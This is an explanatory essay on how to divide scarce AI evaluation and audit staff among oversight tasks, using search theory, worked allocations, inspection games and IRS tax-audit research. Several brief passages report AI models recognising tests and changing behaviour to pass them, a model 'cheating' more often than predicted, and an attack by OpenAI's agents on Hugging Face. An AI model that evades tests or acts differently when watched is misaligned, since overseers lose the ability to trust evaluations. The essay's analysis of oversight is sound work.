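# Allocating scarce AI audit and evaluation staff across oversight tasks

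## Oversight tasks and the staff who do them

AI oversight means checking what AI systems can do and whether the companies that build and use them follow stated rules. Its two main tools are evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and audits, in which someone other than the team responsible checks whether a system or organisation meets a stated claim or rule. Few people can do either well. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. There are far more checks worth making than these people have time for, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

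A team with one free month might receive two requests. A regulator wants it to review the safety documents of ten AI companies, and most will probably have a fault, such as a missing procedure or a promise with nobody named to keep it. A developer wants it to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the test will probably find that it could not. A manager who counts findings will choose the document review, even though missing a fault in the documents may do little harm and missing a dangerous capability in the model could lead to a great many deaths.

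Staff-months are a convenient unit for comparing such requests. One staff-month is one qualified person working for one month, so a team of six with one free month has six staff-months. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assume in *Public vs Private Bodies* that some audits need up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence on a single threat. On that assumption, the team might be too small for the weapons test even if it dropped the document review.

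### Eight tasks and one pool of staff

An oversight task is one kind of checking work that competes for the same staff. At least eight do so:

- Pre-release capability tests measure what a new model can do in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. They need machine-learning engineers working beside specialists in the field.
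- Safeguard tests produce a list of ways round a model's protections, for instance phrasings that get an answer to a request the model ought to refuse. They need people who think like penetration testers, the specialists whom companies hire to break into their own systems.
- Security audits show how well a developer protects its models and data from theft or tampering, and need professionals in cyber, physical and information security.
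- Reviews of safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out the risks it watches for and its planned response, produce a judgement on whether the plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They need compliance auditors who can read records and interview staff.
- Bias audits of deployed tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, produce a comparison of outcomes between groups of people. They need statistics and some discrimination law.
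- Monitoring of systems in use produces a running record of faults and misuse, and a warning when an update has made an older finding stale. It needs software engineers to build the detectors and analysts to judge what the detectors flag.
- Incident investigation produces an account of what went wrong and why. It needs people who can reconstruct events from logs and who know how AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on their own, tend to behave.
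- Building better tests produces no finding about any system, only the instruments for later findings. It needs experienced researchers.

Stein and colleagues match each type of audit to a profession: compliance auditors for governance, security professionals for security, and a mix of engineers, subject experts and social scientists for the models themselves. But the organisations are small and the same people do several tasks, so a shortage in one profession can affect the other audits, even though some specialists, such as virologists, can't do every kind of audit. METR, a US research nonprofit, named three main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025): capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. It also advised companies on their safety policies when it had the chance. METR's list of its 2026 work includes reviews of developers' own risk assessments and an investigation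 of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That investigation presumably took some staff time away from testing.

Outside assessors spread their effort unevenly over the eight tasks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most of the effort went into capability tests and, increasingly, tests of how models tend to behave. Companies' risk governance and safety culture got comparatively little attention. Each assessment also covered a system at one point in time, although companies kept updating the systems. Participation is voluntary, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, decide whom to admit and what they may see. The division of effort therefore need not reflect anyone's judgement about where the harm lies.

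Evaluators also don't agree on the right pattern of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its thinking on which systems and risks outsiders should test, and when, as the start of a conversation rather than as firm recommendations. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says that tests just before release come too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing.

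Test-building is probably the easiest task to put off, since no launch date depends on it. Tests are also getting harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. AI systems cannot yet take over the design work. METR asked models to devise new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable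 Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

### Why money does not quickly become capacity

More money would immediately help with some of these tasks. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) adds that regulators with the legal powers but not the staff mostly react to harm after it happens.

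Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, has said that its problem was talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had about 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and that it has since secured about $71 million in commitments. Leaving aside computing and overheads, that sum would pay about 140 people at the top salary for a year, four times the staff METR had. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive, describing hires from top PhD programmes and contractors who moved into permanent posts. Both accounts can be true, since an organisation can hire well and still hire more slowly than its funds allow.

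Oversight work is hard to staff partly because it requires several kinds of knowledge at once. Evaluation guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for a look at incentives inside the company. People with the technical knowledge have often worked for or alongside a developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that such assessors may still hold shares in the company or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing, which would make the results easier to trust but shrink the pool of auditors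 while each period lasted. They also look to universities for new auditors, but academics would need extra training first.

Some of the work also needs a security clearance, which an evaluator cannot buy. Stein and colleagues suggest clearances for anyone who examines the inner workings of highly capable models, because a record of a model's weaknesses could help someone misuse it. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, sees particular value in outside assessors for classified subjects, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. It also notes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

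A qualified and cleared evaluator still needs access to the model and time to test it. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Extra staff on the same connection would spend most of their time waiting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its public release and narrowed its work to fit, but then got only four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Five people working for four days add up to about one staff-month, but they do not have time to wait for a slow experiment or rethink a test that has failed.

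Developers also compete for the same people, and they pay more than most public bodies can. In 2023 the head of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team set up to evaluate models, conceded that it could not match industry pay and would have to attract researchers by its mission (Computer Weekly, *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*). At about that time, fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into government, according to a Stanford figure cited in Federal Times' *Ideas for AI in government are there. The people aren’t, experts say* (2023). A well-funded nonprofit can offer pay closer to industry levels. METR, for example, now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But if a nonprofit hires from a government team, the number of people doing oversight stays the same.

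### What a check is worth

The hit rate is the share of checks that find a fault. If the team reads ten companies' documents and finds faults in six, the hit rate is 60%. If one weapons test in a hundred finds a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, the hit rate is 1%.

Expected harm averted brings in the stakes:

expected harm averted = chance that a fault exists × chance that the check finds it × harm prevented by finding it

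Suppose each company's documents have an 80% chance of containing a fault, the team has a 75% chance of finding it, and finding it prevents $50,000 of harm. Reviewing one company is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 × $50,000, or $30,000, and the month's ten reviews are worth $300,000. Suppose also that the new model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous capability, the test has a 50% chance of detecting it, and detection would prevent $1 billion of harm. The test is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million. That is over thirty times the value of the ten reviews, although the test is only a sixtieth as likely as a single review to find a problem. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the harm prevented, which is the hardest of them to estimate. If detecting the capability prevented only $30 million of harm, the test and the ten reviews would be worth the same.

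The chance of detection is uncertain too. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. If that happens, the chance of detection falls, and more months on the same test may not raise it again. The formula also leaves out the value of looking for a fault and not finding one. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals.

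Marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of staff time on a task. If the first staff-month on a set of documents turns up five faults and the second turns up one more, the marginal return of the second month is one fault. A manager should compare that one fault, not the average of three a month, with what the second month could achieve elsewhere. Staff time does the most good when moving a month from one task to another would not raise the total benefit. Marginal returns do not always fall from the start, since half the people needed for a weapons test may achieve far less than half of its benefit.

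The deterrence effect is the change in behaviour caused by expecting or remembering a check, rather than by what the check finds. Suppose a regulator announces that it will audit ten of a hundred firms. It finds six faults, while thirty firms it never visits correct their own. A count of findings misses those thirty. Firms that fix their faults in advance also lower the share of audits that find any, so a fall in that share may mean the programme is working. The effect presumably weakens where the auditor needs the company's goodwill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators speak of having to be careful so that companies will let them back in.

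### Two meanings of "paying for itself"

People say oversight "pays for itself" in two senses. In one, called cost recovery, a regulator charges the firms it regulates enough to cover its costs. An agency that spends $10 million a year and collects $10 million in fees pays for itself in this sense even if its inspectors achieve nothing. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI oversight through a mix of public budget and industry fees.

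Some checks bring in more money than they cost, such as a tax audit that takes $1,000 of an auditor's time and recovers $5,000 of unpaid tax. Testing an AI model for weapons risks almost never does, however much good it does, because the people it protects never learn that they were in danger and none of the benefit reaches the evaluator's budget. Fees can fund such a test, but they are not evidence that it was the best use of staff time.

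### Three questions for any inspectorate

Tax offices, nuclear regulators, and workplace and pollution inspectorates had to ration skilled inspectors long before AI models needed testing. We can compare their experience with that of AI oversight by asking three questions.

An inspectorate can rank the same set of checks differently depending on whether it measures their return in money recovered, faults found or injuries prevented, and it tends to get more of whatever it measures.

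An agency may set a fixed minimum for checks that seldom find anything, reduce them when budgets tighten, or drop them without deciding to.

Whoever funds or supplies an evaluator can influence which checks it runs and how frankly it reports the results, even without paying a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free computing and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

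## A worked allocation of evaluators' time

The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when an enemy submarine might be in any of several stretches of sea and the Navy could not search them all thoroughly. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in its Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, worked out how to divide the effort. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) sets out the method for any two related tasks that compete for limited effort, and *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) develops it further. Search teams later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the missing submarine Scorpion in 1968 (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*).

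### The rule

Three numbers describe each task. The chance that a fault exists is p. The avoidable loss, L, is the harm that finding the fault would prevent. The detection rate, a, is how much of the search evaluators complete per staff-month.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, cuts a ship's path into many short segments, each with the same small chance of detecting the target. We can treat staff time in the same way, as a long series of short and independent attempts. Suppose x staff-months contain N attempts, each with a chance ax/N of finding the fault. They all miss with probability (1 − ax/N)^N, which approaches e^(−ax) as N grows (e is about 2.718). The chance of finding the fault is therefore 1 − e^(−ax). If a is 0.5, one month of work finds an existing fault 39% of the time, two months 63% and four months 86%. Each month adds less than the one before,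 because some attempts go over ground that earlier ones have covered. Putting this chance into the formula for expected harm averted gives:

expected harm averted = pL(1 − e^(−ax))

The marginal return is the rate at which this total rises with x:

marginal return = pLa × e^(−ax)

Moving time between tasks stops helping once every staffed task has the same marginal return, which we can call λ (lambda). Setting the marginal return equal to λ and solving for x gives the rule:

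x = (1/a) × ln(pLa/λ), or zero if that is negative

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The manager tries different values of λ until the times for all the tasks add up to the staff time available. A task gets no time if its pLa is below λ, since even its first day would avert less than a day spent elsewhere.

Koopman's submarine is in a single region, so a fruitless search of one region makes the others more likely. In AI oversight, several systems may have faults at once, or none may, and finding no fault in a hiring tool teaches us nothing about another system's weapons capability. The rule still holds, because it only requires that the harm averted on separate tasks can be added together. Koopman also maximized the chance of finding the submarine and valued finding it equally in every region, whereas some AI faults matter far more than others. Iida (1984) gives the searcher a separate reward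 for finding the target in each region, and L has the same role here.

### Three tasks and 24 staff-months

Suppose a team has 24 staff-months to divide among a bias audit of a hiring tool, a check of a developer's safety documents and a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. All the numbers are invented. Losses can be measured in any unit, such as millions of dollars, provided it is the same for every task.

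| Task | p | L | a | Months that avert most harm | Harm averted | Months that find most faults | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-tool bias audit | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Document check | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Weapons-capability test | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 6.1 | 18.4 |
| Total | | | | 24 | 40.3 | 24 | 25.9 |

The times add up to 24 months when λ is about 0.563. For the weapons test, pLa is 0.02 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4, so the test gets 10 × ln(4/0.563) ≈ 19.6 months, or 82% of the team's time. It accounts for under 2% of the faults the team can expect to find, but it averts 34 of the 40 units of expected loss.

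A manager who wanted as many findings as possible would leave L out of the calculation. The weapons test would then get 6.1 months, and the team could expect 1.4 findings instead of 1.0 but would avert 26 units of loss instead of 40. Most of the months moved to the other two tasks would achieve very little, because after four months on the bias audit the team would already have an 86% chance of finding any fault.

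A team with only ten staff-months would drop the document check, because λ rises to about 1.66, just above that check's pLa of 1.6. The allocation is a plan made before any results come in. If the auditors find the hiring tool's fault in their first month, they can spend the remaining 2.3 months elsewhere.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a similar idea on an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They had 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios and gave each scenario an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. They then compared ways of choosing which trials to run, weighting each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, spreading them evenly found 25% of what a tester who knew every outcome in advance could have found. Choosing scenarios by failure rate alone found 67%, and multiplying failure rate by impact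 found 82%. Their best method, which also used features of each scenario to predict failures, found 86%.

Most of that gain came from looking where failures were common, and weighting by impact added less. But the impact scores differed by a factor of five at most, while the losses in the worked example differ by a factor of a thousand. The study also counted a repeat of a known failure the same as a new one, which a real audit team would not do. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with 700 trials, spreading them evenly found 81%.

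### Changing the doubtful numbers

The 2% chance of a weapons capability is probably the least reliable number in the table. If the true chance, p, is only 0.2%, the best plan still gives the weapons test 14.3 months, because extra months on the other two tasks soon add little. Dividing L by ten instead has the same effect, since only the product of p and L matters. A small team's plan would be more sensitive to the change. With five staff-months and the lower p, the weapons test would get no time.

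If the detection rate a for the weapons test is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best plan gives the test 18 months, almost as many as before, but those months avert only 6.6 units of loss. The team would be spending three-quarters of its time on a test that usually fails to detect the problem. It should probably improve the test first, though teams find such work easy to postpone. Suppose that raising a back to 0.1 took 12 of the 24 months. The team could then avert about 29 units in the remaining 12 months, compared with 13 if it used the weak test for all 24.

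The shape of the detection curve may also be wrong. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted that the exponential form is fairly realistic for many military searches but has clear drawbacks elsewhere, and worked out a more general solution. For example, it does not fit a test that needs a long set-up. Suppose the weapons test could detect nothing until the team had spent five months building it. The first month would avert no harm, so a manager who assigned staff one month at a time would never start the test. Yet the best plan would give it about 21 months, including the set-up. For tasks like this, a manager should compare whole programmes rather than single months.

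### What a clean result shows

The weapons test will most likely find nothing, so its value depends on what people can conclude from a clean result. After 19.6 months, the test would still have a 14% chance of missing the capability if the model had it. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that the model has the capability from 2% to about 0.3%. With the weaker test, a clean result after 18 months would lower it only to 1.7%.

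Many tests repeat a trial, such as sending a model a series of requests and counting the harmful answers. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the rate were higher, a set of n trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

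For 300 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of uses. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean trials. If an expert needed one minute to read each answer, reading them all would take over 300 staff-months.

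*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) shows how little a short run can reveal about rare failures. The experimenters made an AI model's software tools fail at chosen rates, the three lowest being 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. They ran 90 sets of trials at these three rates, with at most 50 trials in each set, and saw no failures. From one set alone, someone who didn't know the failure rate could have concluded at most that it was probably below 6%.

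Running more trials is often an inefficient way to strengthen a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. If a skilled attack gets a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts that elicited harm once in 1,000 tries from the dangerous model, and half as often from the acceptable one, would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as far. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both models gives no evidence when it fails.

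All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Testers often write short, artificial requests or pick ones that caused trouble before, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The bound then applies to the failure rate on the test, and the rate in use may be higher or lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had limited access or resources.

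OpenAI researchers tried to close this gap by replaying the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave, then checked those predictions after release. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of difficult prompts. It still underestimated one kind of cheating by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when 35.2 occurred. The main cause seems to have been differences between the replay software and the live service. Realistic requests are therefore not enough if the tools around the model differ.

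Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast risk across many more requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even when the model refuses on the first try, then fit a curve to the ten riskiest requests and extend it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method doesn't help when users make different kinds of requests from those tested.

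Testers may also want to know whether they have missed a whole type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure not yet seen. Testers can check this bound after every session and stop when it is low enough, whereas the 3/n bound assumes that they fixed the number of trials in advance. On a set of coding sessions, getting the bound below 10% took about 3,000 sessions when every session had a reliable label. With an automatic labeller and spot checks, it took nearly 9,000 sessions but only about 900 reliable labels, which could be a good trade where expert time is scarcer than computing. Testers can sample some kinds of session more often than they occur in real use, but they must know by how much.

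### Invented numbers and enormous losses

The 2% is a guess, because nobody has measured the chance that a new model could help someone make a weapon. But every division of staff time implies such a number. A manager who accepts the other figures but gives the weapons test none of the 24 months is acting as if the chance were below about 1 in 245,000. Writing the number down at least lets colleagues challenge it. In its assessment of the chip maker NVIDIA's safety framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends publishing probability and severity scores with the reasons for them.

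When experts disagree about p, the manager can use the average of their estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each one, because expected harm averted rises in proportion to p. Averaging estimates of the detection rate, a, overstates the harm averted, because a higher rate adds less once a test is already likely to succeed. Suppose a for the weapons test is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. If the manager uses the average, 0.055, she will calculate that 19.6 months would avert 26 units of loss, when the correct expected value is 21.

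A more troubling objection is that very small chances of huge losses could take up all the evaluators' time. If we raise L for the weapons test from 2,000 to 20,000, the test gets all 24 months. Apparently, anyone could claim the entire team by describing a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely.

Some of these claims fail because the detection rate is too low. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of two million units has an expected loss of 2 units, more than the document check's 1.6. But if the only available test has a detection rate of 0.01, pLa is 0.02, far below the λ of 0.563, so the test gets no time. People who fear a disaster that nobody knows how to test for have a stronger case for research on tests than for more testing.

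This reply fails if someone raises the loss to two billion units. The result then depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and usually no evidence can distinguish the two. A manager could reasonably limit the share of time given to any task whose p is not based on any observations. In the original example, limiting the weapons test to 12 months would reduce the harm averted from 40 units to 35. That is a moderate sacrifice for protection against one badly wrong guess, though the limit is a judgement and does not follow from the formula.

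### Connected tasks and findings that change nothing

The formula adds up the tasks as if each were separate. In practice, two tests may look for the same fault, so the second adds little once the first has been done well. One check may also show where to look next. If a document check shows that a developer never tested its safeguards, evaluators are more likely to find a serious weakness in them. A manager can treat overlapping tests as a single task, and do a quick check first when its result would redirect a longer one. The document check is then worth more than the single unit of loss it averts directly, because it also guides later work.

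Some findings can't lead to any action, for example because the developer has already released the model or the regulator lacks the power to stop it. The avoidable loss is then zero, however dangerous the fault. A check is worth something only if its result could change a decision. Economists call the resulting improvement in the expected outcome the value of information.

Suppose the developer in the weapons example must also decide whether to release the model, and that release would bring benefits worth 100 units. The expected loss from a weapons capability is 0.02 × 2,000, or 40 units, so without a test the developer releases the model and expects a net gain of 60. With a test of 19.6 months, it releases the model only if the result is clean, and the expected gain rises to about 93. The test is worth 33 units, slightly less than the 34 in the table because the developer also forgoes the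 benefits of release after a dangerous finding. The test has no value if the developer would release the model whatever the result.

Now suppose the benefits of release are only 30 units. Without a test, the developer should hold the model back, since the expected loss is 40. The full test is worth about 24 units, all because a clean result would make release worthwhile. A test shorter than about three months would be worthless, because its chance of detecting the capability would be below 25% and even a clean result would not justify release. Before assigning staff, a manager should therefore ask who will receive the result and what they would do differently.

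### Subjects who adapt

A company, like a submarine, may try to avoid searchers. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that can see how an auditor divides its follow-up work and shifts its own safety effort in response. If developers neglect whatever nobody checks, p rises for the tasks that the auditor has dropped. An allocation based on last year's faults would then be wrong because developers would have shifted their effort in response to it.

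Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are occasions on which the subject could break a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version. In its simplest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and a subject caught breaking the rule loses as much as it would have gained by going undetected. If the inspector always chooses the same period, the subject can safely break the rule in the other. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

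We can check this from the subject's side. Breaking the rule in the first period gains 1 unit two-thirds of the time and loses 1 unit one-third of the time, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting for the second period gains 1 unit only if the inspector has already come, which happens one-third of the time, so the average gain is again 1/3 and neither period is better for the subject.

The inspector does even better by announcing these odds and committing to a random draw. In von Stengel's model, the subject then obeys the rule while any inspections remain and breaks it freely once they run out. An AI evaluator with a yearly budget might therefore publish the odds of a check but keep some inspections in reserve until the end of the year. The model assumes that inspections always catch violations, but AI tests often miss them.

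*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in those 8. A given fault has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Checking ten controls instead of eight raises the single-audit chance to 40%, and so does perfect detection in the original eight. The book's claim that better detection matters more than extra auditors therefore holds here only if better detection costs less, as it may when software can do the checking.

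Heavier fines may not have the expected effect either. In a simple inspection game where neither side commits in advance, a higher fine lets the inspector check less often but doesn't reduce the violation rate, which depends on the inspector's own costs and rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an AI system and its auditor, and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds when the game is repeated. Tax authorities have measured whether real firms respond to the prospect of a check.

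Adaptation and doubtful estimates are together a reason to do a minimum amount of work on every task. Nuclear regulators run baseline programmes of this kind. Setting a minimum usually reduces the harm averted only slightly. In the ten-month example, where the document check got no time, giving it one month would reduce the harm averted from 26.1 units to 25.4. A manager should also never set p to exactly zero, because no later evidence could raise it.

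The team could also choose some of its subjects at random. If it set aside 3 of its 24 months for random audits, and these averted no harm, the total would fall from 40 units to 38. But no developer could be sure of escaping a check, and the results would give the team a measured estimate of p for common faults. A few random audits would almost always find no rare faults, such as a weapons capability, so the estimate of p for those would stay nearly as uncertain as before.

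## Tax audits and the return on an auditor's hour

Tax audits give researchers the best measure of what an inspector's time achieves, because the findings are sums of money. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, knows roughly what it spends on each audit and what it collects afterwards.

### Revenue per dollar spent

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, studied all audits of US taxpayers for the tax years 2010 to 2014. They combined the IRS's logs of individual audits with its internal accounts, so their cost for each audit includes overheads such as management as well as the auditor's time. On average, $1 of audit spending brought in $2.17 directly. Audits of richer people cost more, but the extra tax more than covered the difference. The direct return was $3.20 per dollar for taxpayers between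 the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, and $6.30 for the top 0.1%.

These are average returns, but someone deciding whether to add or cut audits needs the marginal return. Boning and colleagues used the 40% fall in the number of audits over those years to estimate it, and found that it was higher than the average. It would have been lower if the IRS had dropped its least promising audits first, as we might expect, but revenue per audit hardly changed as the number fell. One more audit also cost less than the average audit.

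An invented split of the costs shows how this can happen. Suppose an average audit costs $1,000 and brings in $2,170, and $250 of the cost pays for managers and offices that the agency would keep anyway. One more audit then costs only $750, and its return is $2.89 per dollar instead of $2.17. Cutting an audit likewise saves the agency only $750, rather than the average cost of $1,000. Additional tax audits must eventually bring in less, as additional months do in the worked allocation, but apparently this had not happened within this range.

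Direct revenue leaves out the deterrence effect. Boning and colleagues measured this effect by tracking the later tax payments of people the IRS had randomly selected for audit. Ordinary audits would have given a misleading estimate because the IRS picks returns that look unusual, and an unusual year is often followed by a more normal one even without an audit. When selection is random, the taxpayers who weren't selected show what would have happened without the audit. The extra tax paid in later years was at least three times the revenue from the audit itself, and this ratio was fairly similar across income groups.

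When the two parts are added together, an extra $1 spent auditing people above the 90th percentile yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Moving a dollar from the second group to the first would raise over $7 more, at least for the first few dollars. The totals depend on the assumption that people the IRS suspects respond to an audit much as randomly chosen people do. They also leave out any extra tax people pay because a neighbour was audited, so the full deterrence effect could be larger.

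The IRS handles many audits of poorer taxpayers by mail, at low cost, while the returns of the rich usually need an examiner who can work through a business's books in person. The number of examiners doing in-person audits fell by 25 to 40% between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). If the agency can't hire such examiners quickly, money saved on mail audits won't buy the examiner hours needed for the more profitable in-person audits.

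### Choosing what to predict

The IRS uses an algorithm to help it choose whom to audit. Historically this has been a classifier, which predicts whether a return contains a misstatement but not how large the misstatement is. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* compares this approach with models that predict the amount of unreported income. Predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. More powerful classifiers were better at predicting whether people had misreported but still ignored the amount, and they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

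Taking the cost of each audit into account can shift audits back towards poorer people, because postal audits are so cheap. This is consistent with the finding that audits of the rich raise more per dollar spent. Boning and colleagues report averages for whole income groups, and a model that picks individual tax returns can find cheap and profitable audits even in a group whose average is low. Return per dollar is also a poor guide to fairness, because the agency could meet its revenue target largely by auditing people who can't afford an accountant.

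### Auditing people nobody suspects

Each year the IRS also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns under its National Research Program. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that the number has been falling and that there is pressure to reduce it further. The argument for cutting these audits is that auditors usually collect more when they follow a suspicion than when they pick a return at random.

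The agency keeps the random audit programme because it can't work out how common evasion is from ordinary audits. If auditors find faults in 60% of the returns they suspect, the agency still knows little about the returns they left alone. The law requires the IRS to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which was around $440 billion a year when the two papers on audit selection appeared. Random audits also improve the selection of returns for ordinary audits. If a model is trained only on returns that auditors suspected, it won't flag a kind of evasion that nobody suspected, and auditors will keep looking elsewhere. Boning and colleagues also needed the random selection to measure deterrence soundly.

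An agency can get some of this information without setting aside a separate group of audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* proposes giving suspicious returns a high chance of selection and all others a small one, then correcting the estimates for these unequal chances. In tests on IRS data, this method gave unbiased estimates of evasion and brought in about as much revenue as methods designed mainly to raise revenue.

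An invented example shows the correction. An inspector oversees 1,000 firms and suspects 100 of them. She audits 50 of the suspects and 30 of the other 900, both chosen at random, and finds faults in 25 suspects and 3 others. Her hit rate is 28 out of 80, or 35%. But each audited suspect represents 2 firms and each of the others represents 30, so she estimates that 25 × 2 + 3 × 30 = 140 of the 1,000 firms have faults, or 14%. The estimate is fragile, because finding one more faulty firm among the 30 would have raised it to 17%. If the unsuspected firms had had no chance of selection, she could not have estimated the rate for all 1,000.

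### Evasion that random audits missed

Random selection removes the bias in whom auditors visit, but it doesn't help them recognise faults they would otherwise miss. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people had failed to report about 4% of their true income overall, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% of earners. These figures include only the unreported income that auditors detected, so they don't show that the very rich were the most honest taxpayers or that auditing them was a waste of time.

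The IRS's ordinary audits found over twenty times as much evasion among the top 0.01% as the random audits suggested for the whole group. They reached only 17% of the group in an average year, but recommended $967 million a year in additional tax, at least 1.2% of everything the group owed. The random audits implied that the group was evading less than 0.05%. The random estimate is imprecise for so few people, but Guyton and colleagues judge it precise enough to rule out evasion at even twice the level that the ordinary audits found.

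Much of the evasion that audits missed was offshore. In 2008 the US government began to force foreign banks to hand over records, and thousands of Americans declared accounts in tax havens. Guyton and colleagues found 187 first-time declarers whom the IRS had already audited at random. The auditors had flagged a problem with the account in fewer than five cases. They had not specifically checked for foreign accounts before the 2009 tax year, but even after they began to, they flagged fewer than five of the 41 people audited.

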